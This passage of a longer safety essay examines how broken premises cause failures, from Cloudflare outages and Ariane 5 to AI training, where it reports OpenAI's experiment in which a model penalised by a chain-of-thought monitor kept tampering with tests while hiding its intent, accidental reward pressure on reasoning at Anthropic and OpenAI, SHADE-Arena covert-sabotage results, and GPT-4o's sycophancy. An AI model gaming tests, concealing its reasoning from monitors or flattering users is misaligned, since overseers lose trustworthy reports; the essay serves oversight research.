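The scoring model uses a file of "features", the traits of a request that it bases its prediction on. Every five minutes, a program rebuilt this file by querying a database and sent it to Cloudflare's machines around the world. The software on those machines set aside memory for at most 200 features. The file held about 60, well under the limit, but it would stay that small only as long as the query returned each feature once.

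At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the database's permissions to make access more secure and easier to control. Users could now see the details of a second set of tables beneath the ones they normally queried. The program's query did not specify which set to use, so it began to return duplicates. Prince writes that this more than doubled the rows in the response, but the file must have more than tripled to pass the limit from about 60 features.

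The assumption was old, and the query did not state it. An engineer working on database permissions had little reason to think about a memory limit in the bot-scoring software. Cloudflare was making the permissions change gradually, one part of the database at a time, which is normally a good precaution. But because bots change tactics quickly, Cloudflare distributed each new feature file across its network as fast as it could, so the effects of the permissions change still spread suddenly.

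Machines that received the oversized file returned error pages instead of websites. In his main account, Prince says the first failures came at 11:20, but his timeline lists the first errors on customers' traffic at 11:28. An automated test detected a problem at 11:31, but staff took two more hours to find the cause. Only part of the database had changed, so some runs of the query produced a good file and others a bad one, and the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. Staff suspected an attack, especially after Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, happened to go down too. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was responsible, and by 14:30 most traffic was flowing normally.

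The exposure interval was therefore at least two and a half hours, even though the alarm came within half an hour. Engineers who know something is wrong may still not know which premise has failed.

The permissions change would have been harmless if the query had included one more condition, naming the database it needed. Cloudflare could also have counted the features before distributing the file. In May, Cloudflare (2026) described broader measures that its engineers had adopted since the outage. They now release most configuration changes gradually and reverse them automatically if the network's health declines, and AI reviewers check all new code against mandatory engineering rules. Cloudflare believes that these rules would have stopped the faulty code behind the November outage before it entered service. That is plausible for the code that mishandled the oversized file, but a reviewer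 or a rule would still have had to recognise the assumption in the query.

### Configuration drift and faulty configuration

Configuration drift occurs when the settings or software running on a system diverge from those that were intended or assessed. Knight, for example, intended all eight servers to run the new code, but the eighth did not. An automatic comparison of each server's software with the approved version would have found the discrepancy, even if the person who set up the check had never heard of Power Peg.

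Every Cloudflare machine loaded the latest feature file, as the company intended, but the file itself was faulty. An engineer who compared any machine with the company's plan for it would therefore have found no drift. To find this kind of fault, an engineer has to test the content of the configuration, for instance by counting the features, as well as check that it arrived.

It is also not enough for machines to match one another. While trying to stop the unwanted trades, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. All eight servers then matched, but orders marked "yes" kept arriving and now started Power Peg on every server, instead of just the one that had lacked the new code.

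The result of a comparison also depends on what the engineer compares the system with. In the coding-agent example, the engineer would immediately find the gap by comparing the system with the routing that the safety team assessed, but would find nothing wrong by comparing it with the infrastructure team's plan, because the plan includes the route that bypasses the monitor.

### When a check does the damage

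In the Ariane and Cloudflare cases, an automatic check ran correctly and the response to it caused the failure, so adding more checks might not have prevented either one.

Ariane's guidance computers detected that the horizontal bias would not fit, and their specification required the processor to shut down after any such error. The Ariane programme had concentrated on random hardware faults, for which shutting down was sensible because a working unit could take over from a broken one. But neither unit had a hardware fault, and the number that would not fit came from a routine that no longer had any purpose. The Board thought the computers could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's attitude.

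At Cloudflare, the bot-scoring software correctly reported an error when the number of features exceeded its limit. The surrounding program had no way to handle the error, so it crashed, and visitors lost access to websites, many of which were not using bot scoring.

Some of Cloudflare's customers were still on an older version of the program, which kept their websites online but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots would have turned away many real visitors, while those who did not use the scores noticed nothing. Because the older version kept running, it was harder to tell that the scores were wrong. Deciding how a program should respond to a failed check is therefore a separate design problem from writing the check.

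### A comparable failure in 2026

Less than two months later, Cloudflare had another similar incident. Its free 1.1.1.1 service looks up a website's numerical address from its name. When a name is an alias for another name, the answer contains both the alias and the final address. Some programs read the answer once, from top to bottom, and find the address only if the alias comes first.

Cloudflare had always put aliases first in its DNS responses. In December 2025 its engineers rewrote a few lines of code to save memory, and the new code sometimes put them last. *What came first* (Neuteboom, 2026) reports that the update began to reach servers worldwide late on 7 January 2026. Lookups failed for users of a standard Linux component, and three models of Cisco network switch restarted repeatedly. Cloudflare declared an incident at 18:19 UTC on 8 January and finished reversing the update about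 an hour and a half later.

The premise here was that the records would stay in the same order, and most of the people who relied on it worked outside Cloudflare. The 1987 technical standard is ambiguous about the order, so Cloudflare's engineers had not written a test to check that it stayed constant, though one would have taken a few lines. Cloudflare has since restored the old order and proposed a clearer standard.

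The incident also shows that a gradual release limits the damage only if engineers are measuring something that the broken assumption affects. The update spent four weeks in Cloudflare's testing environment, then took almost 18 hours to reach 90 percent of servers, and the company declared an incident only after that.

Cloudflare had another outage on 20 February 2026, during its work to make changes safer. Engineers had automated the removal of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. The new program's query for addresses awaiting deletion left a value blank, so the system returned every address in the service. Cloudflare withdrew about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of those that customers had brought to it, before an engineer stopped the program. The cause was a bug in new code rather than an old assumption that had stopped being true, but the outage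 shows that work on safeguards can also introduce risky changes.

### Whether the broken premises were obvious

The engineers in these accounts did not know, as readers now do, which of the thousands of details would matter. The Ariane Inquiry Board acknowledged that the project's reviewers had dealt successfully with thousands of potential failures, and that errors like the fatal one are not easy to detect. To a reviewer at the time, the horizontal bias was one variable among many in a unit with a good record.

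Hindsight is less of a problem for a check that somebody could have specified without knowing which premise would fail. Ariane's engineers could have tested the guidance units on the planned trajectory without suspecting the horizontal bias, and they had once planned to include the real units in their simulations. At Knight, a second technician would only have had to check that all eight servers had the new code. Cloudflare could have rejected any file that its software couldn't load, whatever had gone wrong in the database.

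The 737 MAX and the 2026 lookup failure are harder cases. Testing MCAS at its full authority was an obvious step for anyone who knew that Boeing had raised the limit and was also responsible for the hazard rating, but the people who knew about the change were not the ones responsible for the rating. In the lookup failure, a careful engineer could have read the standard and reasonably decided that the order of the records did not matter.

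Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate real price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist. According to the SEC, it did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, a criticism that does not rely on hindsight from August 2012.

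Hindsight also affects which cases people study. Investigators write reports about failures, but few people record the assumptions that survived a change. Four failures can therefore show how changes break premises, but not how often, or whether a check would be worth the effort if it also had to cover all the changes that do no harm. The engineers on Ariane had practical reasons to limit their checks. Protecting every variable would have used up scarce computing capacity, and the Board accepted that the reasons for leaving the real guidance units out of the simulations were technically valid.

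The evidence that the missing checks would have worked is strongest for Ariane, because engineers later ran the simulation and reproduced the failure. The SEC wrote only that a double-check "could have" found the missing code at Knight, though a competent one very likely would have. Cloudflare's confidence in its new rules is the company's own assessment. For the 737 MAX, how much reopening the hazard assessment would have helped depends on how realistically the simulator tests would have represented an emergency.

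### Safety and availability

Only the 737 MAX accidents were safety failures in the sense that people died. Ariane 5 had no crew, and its wreckage fell on swamp and savanna near the launch site, so only the rocket and its mission were lost. Knight lost money, and its failure also distorted the prices that other investors paid and received. Cloudflare's outage mainly made services unavailable.

Even at Cloudflare, the outage slightly weakened some protections. Its e-mail security product detected spam less accurately after losing a source of information about senders, although the company saw no critical effect on customers. Its login service instead blocked most users who tried to sign in during the first part of the outage, so the failed attempts gave no one access to a protected application.

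Outages are useful for studying how premises break, but they make discovery seem faster than it often is. Cloudflare's automated test detected a problem three minutes after the first errors on customers' traffic, because a website that does not load is easy to recognise. The 737 MAX carried passengers from 2017 until October 2018 before an accident exposed a faulty premise about how crews would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. Flights on which MCAS did not activate provided no evidence about that premise. An AI company's monitor is in a similar position if it exists to catch sabotage that is rare or has not yet happened.

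## Chains of thought exposed to reward: how two AI companies broke their own training rule

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to keep their reward code from reading chains of thought, and both found that it was reading some anyway. Nobody has reported an accident as a result, and there has been no official investigation of the code like those that followed the failures of Ariane 5 and Knight Capital. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own disclosures and from reviews of them by two research organisations, Redwood Research and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

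### How a score can teach a model to hide its reasoning

Reinforcement learning makes the text of a model's high-scoring attempts more likely, including the chain of thought, even when the score depends only on the result. As long as the reward code ignores the reasoning, the model gains nothing by making it look innocent. A model that is going to cheat will often write out its plan, because planning in words helps it with difficult tasks.

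Suppose that honest attempts at a coding task succeed 30 percent of the time, while tampering with the tests always works. If each success earns one point, honest work earns 0.3 points on average and tampering earns 1. The model learns to tamper, and anyone who reads its chain of thought can see that it does. The developer then adds a penalty, so that an attempt earns nothing if the model has written about tampering. Honest work still earns 0.3 points on average, but tampering without mentioning it earns 1. Training can only reinforce what the model already does from time to time. If the model sometimes tampers without writing about it, that behaviour earns the most points and becomes more common.

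A developer can create the same incentive by accident. Some work, such as a written report, is hard for a simple program to score, so the developer uses a grading model. If that model receives the full record of an attempt, it may lower the score because the reasoning looks careless or alarming, even though nobody asked it to assess the reasoning.

### OpenAI's experiment with a penalised chain of thought

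*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI in March 2025, describes an experiment in which a model learned to hide its reasoning in this way. The researchers first measured how much the chain of thought helps a monitor. An advanced model they were training to write code had found two ways to pass tests without solving the tasks: ending the program early and skipping the tests. A monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs caught 60 percent of these cases, while one that also read the chain of thought caught 95 percent.

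They then trained a less advanced model on similar tasks. For each task, the model received a small codebase with some failing tests and earned a reward if all the tests passed. The researchers instructed it not to edit the tests but did not prevent it from doing so. They counted an attempt as cheating if all the tests passed but at least one failed after they restored the original versions. The model soon learned to cheat, and its chain of thought showed this openly. By halfway through training, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost every case.

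A second model had to pass the tests without triggering that monitor. It solved more tasks honestly than the first model and cheated less, so a developer who looked only at those results would have called the penalty a success. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to almost zero. In one example, the model's chain of thought covers several strategies and some functions to double-check, and the model then edits a test so that it passes trivially.

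It would also have been hard to tell when the change happened. Early in training, the penalty brought only benefits. About a quarter of the way through, when the researchers used the monitor to screen the second model's solutions, the share of accepted solutions that cheated was rising quickly. They could see this only because they had designed tasks where they could detect cheating without the monitor. On most real tasks, a developer would see only that the monitor had stopped raising flags.

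The experiment differs from the later accidents in important ways. The penalty applied to every attempt and targeted exactly the text the monitor looked for, which is about as strong as such pressure can be. The cheating was also simple enough to need little planning, and a monitor that also read the model's actions would have detected the edited tests. Baker and colleagues thought weaker pressures might have similar effects but had no evidence yet. They had applied one such pressure themselves by using the monitor's flags to decide which faulty training tasks to repair, which left the model free to practise any cheating the monitor missed.

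In the joint position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called on developers to consider how their decisions affect the monitoring of chains of thought, because the opportunity to read them may be fragile. OpenAI's follow-up, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), suggests that reward code is not the only threat. It examines how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what their chain of thought contains. Better initial training on text improves the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase the second. OpenAI considers both measures imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

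### Anthropic's leaks

The first problem to come to light concerned Claude Opus 4, the subject of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report. While reviewing the report, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

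In the final version, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its reasoning, and wrote that it had no strict policy against such pressure. The premise had never been true of Opus 4, so this is not a case of a later change silently invalidating it. Anthropic had given a reviewer a false assurance about its training and discovered the error only because the reviewer asked a second question.

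Anthropic then moved away from this kind of pressure in newer models so that it could rely somewhat more on their reasoning. In December 2025 it added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 stating that it was still refraining from training on the chain of thought, giving outsiders a published statement to rely on.

Two separate errors then affected Claude Opus 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the smaller one, which exposed chains of thought to reward in fewer than 0.01 percent of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic noticed this error and disclosed it in the model's system card. The larger error remained, even though staff had just dealt with another breach of the same rule.

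Anthropic disclosed the larger error in its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026). A technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, or attempts at a task. The episodes came from three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which score answers by predicting how much people would like them. The same error had affected the training of at least two other models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

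Redwood does not know the cause, but it suspects that many groups were building training tasks in parallel, that any of them could have exposed the chain of thought, and that nobody was directly responsible for checking them all. If so, the error closely fits the definition of silent erosion, because engineers trying to teach a model to do office work invalidated a premise that no team was responsible for checking.

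Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives new estimates for six models, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report* and describes as lower bounds. The estimate for Mythos Preview is lower than in April, but the list now includes more models. Anthropic also admitted that it found more sources of leakage after believing it had removed almost all of them.

Redwood had argued that the error was easy to catch. It estimated that someone who knew to look for chains of thought would probably have found the leak in Mythos Preview by reading 100 random examples of what the reward code received. If 8 percent of episodes leak, the chance that 100 random episodes include at least one leak is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98 percent. The table repeats this calculation with the August estimates.

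| Model | Episodes with a leak | Chance that 100 random episodes include one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

Redwood also thought that a few hours' work would have exposed the error when it appeared in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The August estimate makes this doubtful for Opus 4.6, since a reader sampling episodes at random would have needed about 1,500 for a 95 percent chance of seeing a leak. But if the leaks came from particular tasks, as they did in Mythos Preview, reading a few episodes from each kind of task would have found them much sooner. Redwood estimated that in a couple of weeks one person could have set up a process that caught most faulty tasks before training.

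Anthropic's new controls aim to reduce leakage to less than 0.1 percent of episodes, according to a news story carried by Webull. That would be a large improvement, but a safety argument could then assume only that the chain of thought seldom reaches the reward code, rather than never, and would need evidence that leakage this rare is acceptable. The smaller error in Opus 4.6 would have met the new target, yet Redwood thinks it could plausibly have affected the model's behaviour, especially because it came so late in training.

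Outside reviewers are more likely to catch such a mistake if they can question the company. In 2025, METR sent Anthropic follow-up questions and interviewed an employee. For the August 2026 report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version, which makes it harder to find an error that Anthropic has missed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they describe their review as relatively lightweight and say they expect different terms for future reviews.

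### OpenAI's graders

When Redwood criticised Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping this kind of pressure off its models' reasoning. OpenAI's models seemed to describe their intent to misbehave quite readily, and Redwood had heard that some OpenAI staff were working hard to protect the chain of thought.

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. It had built an automated system to detect training on chains of thought and used it to scan earlier training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the scan found that grading models had read the chain of thought during the training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that read the chain of thought scored about 1.5 percent of attempts.

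Redwood's earlier praise was reasonable given what outsiders could see. A model that openly describes some of its bad intentions may still have learned to leave out others, so no one can tell from its chain of thought how the developer trained it. OpenAI had to inspect the training records to find out, and until then its own staff may have had no better grounds for confidence than Redwood had.

### Whether the leaks did any harm

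OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have substantially affected how well people can monitor the affected models, and Redwood mostly agrees. OpenAI found that access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the scores its graders gave. Its monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour, also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that the monitorability score was unaffected, but it did not do a rerun for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

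Redwood estimates that this investigation removed 80 percent of the additional concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. The remaining concern is about a rare but important effect. Suppose the model mentions wanting power for itself in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers its score only in those. The model would learn to stop mentioning this goal while still having it. The rest of its reasoning would stay the same, so the monitorability score would not change. Redwood puts the chance that the leak taught OpenAI's models to suppress such goals, or other concerning thoughts, at perhaps 3 percent.

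OpenAI's comparison of graders cannot rule out such a small effect. Two graders that never see the chain of thought, but have slightly different instructions, might disagree on 3 percent of attempts. With that much disagreement, OpenAI would not have noticed if access to the chain of thought had changed 1 percent of the scores.

Even a tiny effect could matter because companies train on so much text. Redwood assumes ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for the whole reinforcement learning run. If the grader read 1.5 percent of the attempts and the chain of thought changed 1 percent of those scores, the pressure would have affected 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood considers it plausible that this exceeds the amount used in almost any published study of how quickly such training damages monitoring.

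In the power-seeking scenario, the affected share is 1.5 percent of 0.1 percent, or 1.5 attempts in 100,000. Redwood's review gives this as 1.5 in 10,000, ten times too high. The correct figure corresponds to 150 million tokens, so the comparison with published studies is less clear here.

Redwood also offers a rule of thumb for weak pressure. If the chain of thought causes one ten-thousandth of the total variation in reward, training on a million attempts would change it about as much as training on 100 attempts in which the reward depended only on the chain of thought. This follows from the simplest form of reinforcement learning with small adjustments at each step, and Redwood acknowledges that the companies' own training teams probably know much more about whether it holds in practice. Redwood would like OpenAI to publish a similar ratio, which would give outsiders a direct estimate of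 the pressure.

OpenAI ran experiments in which it deliberately graded chains of thought. All but one exposed more samples to grading than the accident had for any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for those properties, which include how confident the reasoning sounds. But a model's habit of occasionally mentioning a bad motive might change at a different rate, which the experiments did not test.

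Even in Redwood's scenario, a monitor would probably detect harmful actions about as well as before, since the model's reasoning would still tend to reveal what it was doing. The developer would mainly lose evidence about what the model wants. Redwood's assessment also relies on trusting OpenAI, which stated in several places that something was fine without sharing its evidence. Redwood writes that the disclosure would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had reported selectively.

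The evidence on Mythos Preview is less reassuring. In April, Anthropic did not know whether the leak had significantly affected the model's reasoning. In one test, the model solved mathematics problems just as well when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, which suggested that it was not writing in a private code. This test would not detect a model that had learned to leave things out of its reasoning.

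In another test, SHADE-Arena, a model must complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one while a monitor tries to catch it. Mythos Preview succeeded undetected in about 3.8 percent of attempts with long chains of thought, up from about zero for earlier models. A second test of the same skill showed no clear change. According to thezvi's summary of the August report, Anthropic now believes that the leaks made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor, and cites SHADE-Arena as evidence. Mythos Preview is also much more capable than earlier models, so the test alone cannot separate the effect of the leaks from that of greater ability.

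Tests like SHADE-Arena measure whether a model can hide its reasoning when told to. Redwood expects that training against the chain of thought mostly changes what a model tends to write when it doesn't need to write it. A model could therefore be bad at hiding a secret on request and still have learned to omit an unflattering motive. The same caution applies to the chain-of-thought controllability score, which OpenAI first published for GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the affected models. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, an accompanying study found that reasoning models almost always fail when they try to steer their chain of thought. It is reassuring that models have so little of this ability, but the finding is weaker evidence about what they leave out by habit.

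The accidents may also matter less than other features of training. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, suspects that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, and that the accidents are not the main cause. Anthropic's models sometimes do their thinking in the answer, which is supposed to be rewarded. If a model does not distinguish strongly between its answer and its chain of thought, training pressure on the answer can also affect the chain of thought without anyone breaking the rule.

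### Whether the premise was load-bearing

Anthropic's overall conclusion held after each discovery, though it did depend weakly on the premise. For Opus 4, METR still agreed that the risk was very low after it learned about the training pressure. Its main objection was that a model might hide a bad goal without ever reasoning about it in words, especially if training had discouraged such reasoning. This possibility slightly reduced METR's confidence in the conclusion.

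The April 2026 report on Mythos Preview depended even less on the model's candour. Anthropic wrote that it had little confidence in any leading model to give a complete account of its reasoning. The report relied on the more modest claim that a model which leaves a subject out of its chain of thought loses the benefit of reasoning about it there. The model would have to do all its thinking about that subject within the computation that produces each single token, which limits how sophisticated a plan it can form. The paraphrase test matters because a leak that taught the model to reason in code would refute this claim, though one that only taught it to omit subjects would not.

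Redwood agrees that Anthropic did not rely much on the chain of thought, and thinks the company probably takes more care over more central premises. But the August report begins its core argument with the claim that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and Anthropic acknowledges in the report that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Part of the evidence for it, thezvi notes, is that models struggle to keep things out of their chains of thought. Leaks that make a model better at keeping secrets therefore bear directly on the claim.

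OpenAI depends on the premise more heavily. It calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases. A monitor can also use a model's actions or internal activity, but OpenAI has so far relied partly on the chain of thought. The invented company with the coding agent relies on the premise most directly, because half its evidence about the agent's behaviour is that no chain of thought contained a plan for sabotage.

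A safety argument can also come to depend on a premise after that premise has failed. Anthropic stopped applying training pressure to chains of thought in 2025 because it wanted to rely on them more in future. As its models become more capable, it is less able to argue that they can't do serious harm, and their reasoning would be more useful as evidence. The leaks weaken that evidence before Anthropic has come to depend on it.

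### How later models inherit the effect

Repairing the reward code does not undo past training. Cloudflare's network recovered when the company restored a correct file, but a model that has learned to leave certain thoughts out will keep doing so until further training changes it. It may also pass this behavior on to other models.

Developers often train a new model to imitate transcripts from earlier ones, including their chains of thought, before reinforcement learning. If the earlier model had learned to keep suspicious reasoning out of its transcripts, the new model starts with the same style, even though no reward code has ever read its own reasoning. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that this early stage could introduce habits that reinforcement learning would later strengthen.

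Anthropic used this method for Mythos Preview. It had trained the earlier models in a similar way on still earlier ones, going back to models with some incentive to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. Some of the transcripts had also passed through filters with access to the chain of thought. A filter assigns no reward, but if it removes transcripts in which the reasoning looks bad, the new model is trained only on examples in which the reasoning looks good.

 

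OpenAI also sometimes trains its models on the outputs of earlier ones. Redwood worries that if the company builds future models largely from flawed predecessors, their problems will be hard to fix. The old effects may also be hard to find in retrospect. A commenter on Redwood's review added that this kind of training could cause trouble even when the earlier model was sound, because a new model trained on tidy reasoning might learn that its own reasoning should look tidy.

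Nobody has published a measurement of how much concealment passes from one model to the next. OpenAI found that text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. This makes it more plausible that concealment is passed on, but a model with more control won't necessarily use it to hide anything. The reader who commented on the review was unsure how much either effect matters in practice.

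The premise also has to cover earlier models whose transcripts the new model learned from. A company could truthfully report that its reward code never read its newest model's chain of thought, even if that model had learned to imitate the transcripts of a predecessor whose reasoning the reward code did read. To rely on the newest model's chain of thought, the company would need to know how it trained the earlier models, which transcripts it reused, and what its filters removed.

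## When the deployed AI system is no longer the one that was assessed

In April 2024 some users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted a reply from Jason Clinton of Anthropic. Clinton said the company kept the model in a file that never changed and loaded it onto tens of thousands of identical servers running the same software. He did not see "anywhere where drift could happen".

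Safety arguments for AI models usually assume that the deployed system is the one that was assessed, as the argument for the invented coding agent does. But people reach a model through servers, written instructions, tools and filters, and engineers keep changing all of these after the tests. They also retrain and compress the model.

### Faults in the servers that run the model

By August 2025 Anthropic was running Claude on three kinds of hardware, and users were complaining again. This time the company found three faults that had intermittently made Claude's answers worse for several weeks, although nothing was wrong with the models. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains how each fault arose.

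On 5 August, 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began to be misrouted to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming version able to read much longer texts. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work among servers, and the misrouted share rose to 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the fault affected some people repeatedly. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

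The second fault was a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's chips. From 25 August it occasionally made a model produce tokens that should almost never appear, such as a Thai character in the middle of an English answer.

The third fault appeared when engineers removed a workaround. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and other software then picks from the likeliest. In December 2024 engineers had noticed that the likeliest token sometimes vanished from the list, and had added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote this software, believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and took the workaround out. But it had also been hiding a different fault, in a shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens that sometimes returned completely wrong results. As with the counter that Knight Capital moved in 2005, the engineers didn't know everything the old code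 did.

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations throughout, but none captured the problem. The company said this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a few bad tokens may not change a test result. It also said that privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and that nobody immediately connected a sharp rise in complaints on 29 August with that day's routine change. Detailed reports from users helped engineers isolate the faults, according to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident.

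Tests can also miss a routing fault because it affects so few requests. Suppose a company sends 500 test questions through its live service while 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong servers. On average, four questions will be misrouted. Even if the model fails all four, its score falls by less than one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between runs. If the company runs the test on separate servers, the fault doesn't affect the score.

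Anthropic responded by making its evaluations more sensitive and running them continuously on the systems that serve the public. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was more struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. A unit test could have caught the faulty shortcut, but only a test on the live service would have had a chance of catching the misrouting.

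For about a month, a fault that sometimes discarded the most likely next token silently weakened the premise that the served model behaves like the tested one. It is less certain whether the fault undermined any safety claim, because Anthropic described the harm as lost quality. But a refusal is also a sequence of tokens, so the fault could in principle have discarded the start of one.

### A coding agent that lost its earlier reasoning

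Clinton's premise can hold for the model and still fail for the product. In spring 2026, Claude Code users reported that the agent had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes did not affect customers who used the same models directly.

The most instructive change was meant to save money and time. Claude Code normally keeps the agent's reasoning in the conversation, so that on later turns the agent can see why it made an edit. On 26 March engineers shipped a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session, so the agent continued working with less and less record of its reasons.

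The change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, tests of the whole product, and use by Anthropic's staff. An unrelated experiment and a display change had hidden the symptom from staff. According to InfoQ (2026), staff were also using different versions of the product than the public was. A user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that the agent had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after releasing it.

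Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty change. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the other codebases involved, while Opus 4.6 did not. The bug lay where three parts of the system met, so a reviewer who saw only the edited file had little chance of recognising it.

An earlier change, on 4 March, had lowered the default amount of reasoning the agent does before it acts. Anthropic announced the change and explained it to users, so it was not silent in the ordinary sense. But if a company had tested its agent at the higher setting, its results would apply to an agent that most customers no longer had.

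### Reward signals that outweighed an older one

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI recognised that such behaviour could be dangerous for people who had mental health problems or had come to depend emotionally on the chatbot.

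OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early explanation. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI adds together several reward signals that measure different qualities of an answer, such as whether it is correct or whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

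In an invented example, a user describes a bad business plan, and the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.2 points higher than a flattering one. Engineers test two new signals, each of which scores the flattering answer 0.15 points higher. When either signal is added alone, the honest answer still leads by 0.05 points. When both are added, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 points and the model learns to flatter, a problem that testing each signal separately would not have revealed.

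Like Anthropic's workaround, the primary signal had a second function that nobody had built a check for. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but it did not require updates to pass a sycophancy test before release. The tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

OpenAI had some warning of the loss, because some of its expert testers reported before launch that the model felt "slightly off". The company launched it anyway because test scores were good and users in a small trial had liked the new version. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was poor evidence about whether the model was too flattering, since people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly.

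OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and engineers changed the model's instructions that night as a stopgap. They began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI may now block a release over behaviour problems and has been adding tests for sycophancy. Those tests will help with sycophancy, but the next change in the balance of signals may bring out another tendency that nobody has written a test for.

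### Instructions that the company did not intend

Most chatbots receive a system prompt, written instructions that the developer places before the user's message. Developers can change it in minutes without retraining the model, so a reviewer can easily consider the change minor.

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed a change to "upstream" code, which runs before the model does, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time the previous evening, an update had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed in force for 16 hours. xAI's engineers found the lines responsible by removing them one at a time. These were instructions not to worry about offending people, to match the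 tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human, and under them Grok tended to join in when a post was hateful.

If this account is right, Grok's case is a clear example of silent erosion, because an engineer working on other code made the wrong instructions active. But it may not be the whole explanation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had deliberately edited Grok's published instructions a few days earlier, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls the company's explanation a flimsy excuse and notes that the revised instructions still encouraged such claims if evidence supported them. A deliberate edit with foreseeable effects is not silent erosion, but outsiders can't tell how much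 each change contributed because they cannot see the code.

xAI responded in part by publishing the new system prompt. This lets people criticise the instructions, but a reader of a published prompt cannot tell whether other code adds to it before it reaches the model. To confirm which instructions are in force, an engineer has to inspect the complete text that the model receives.

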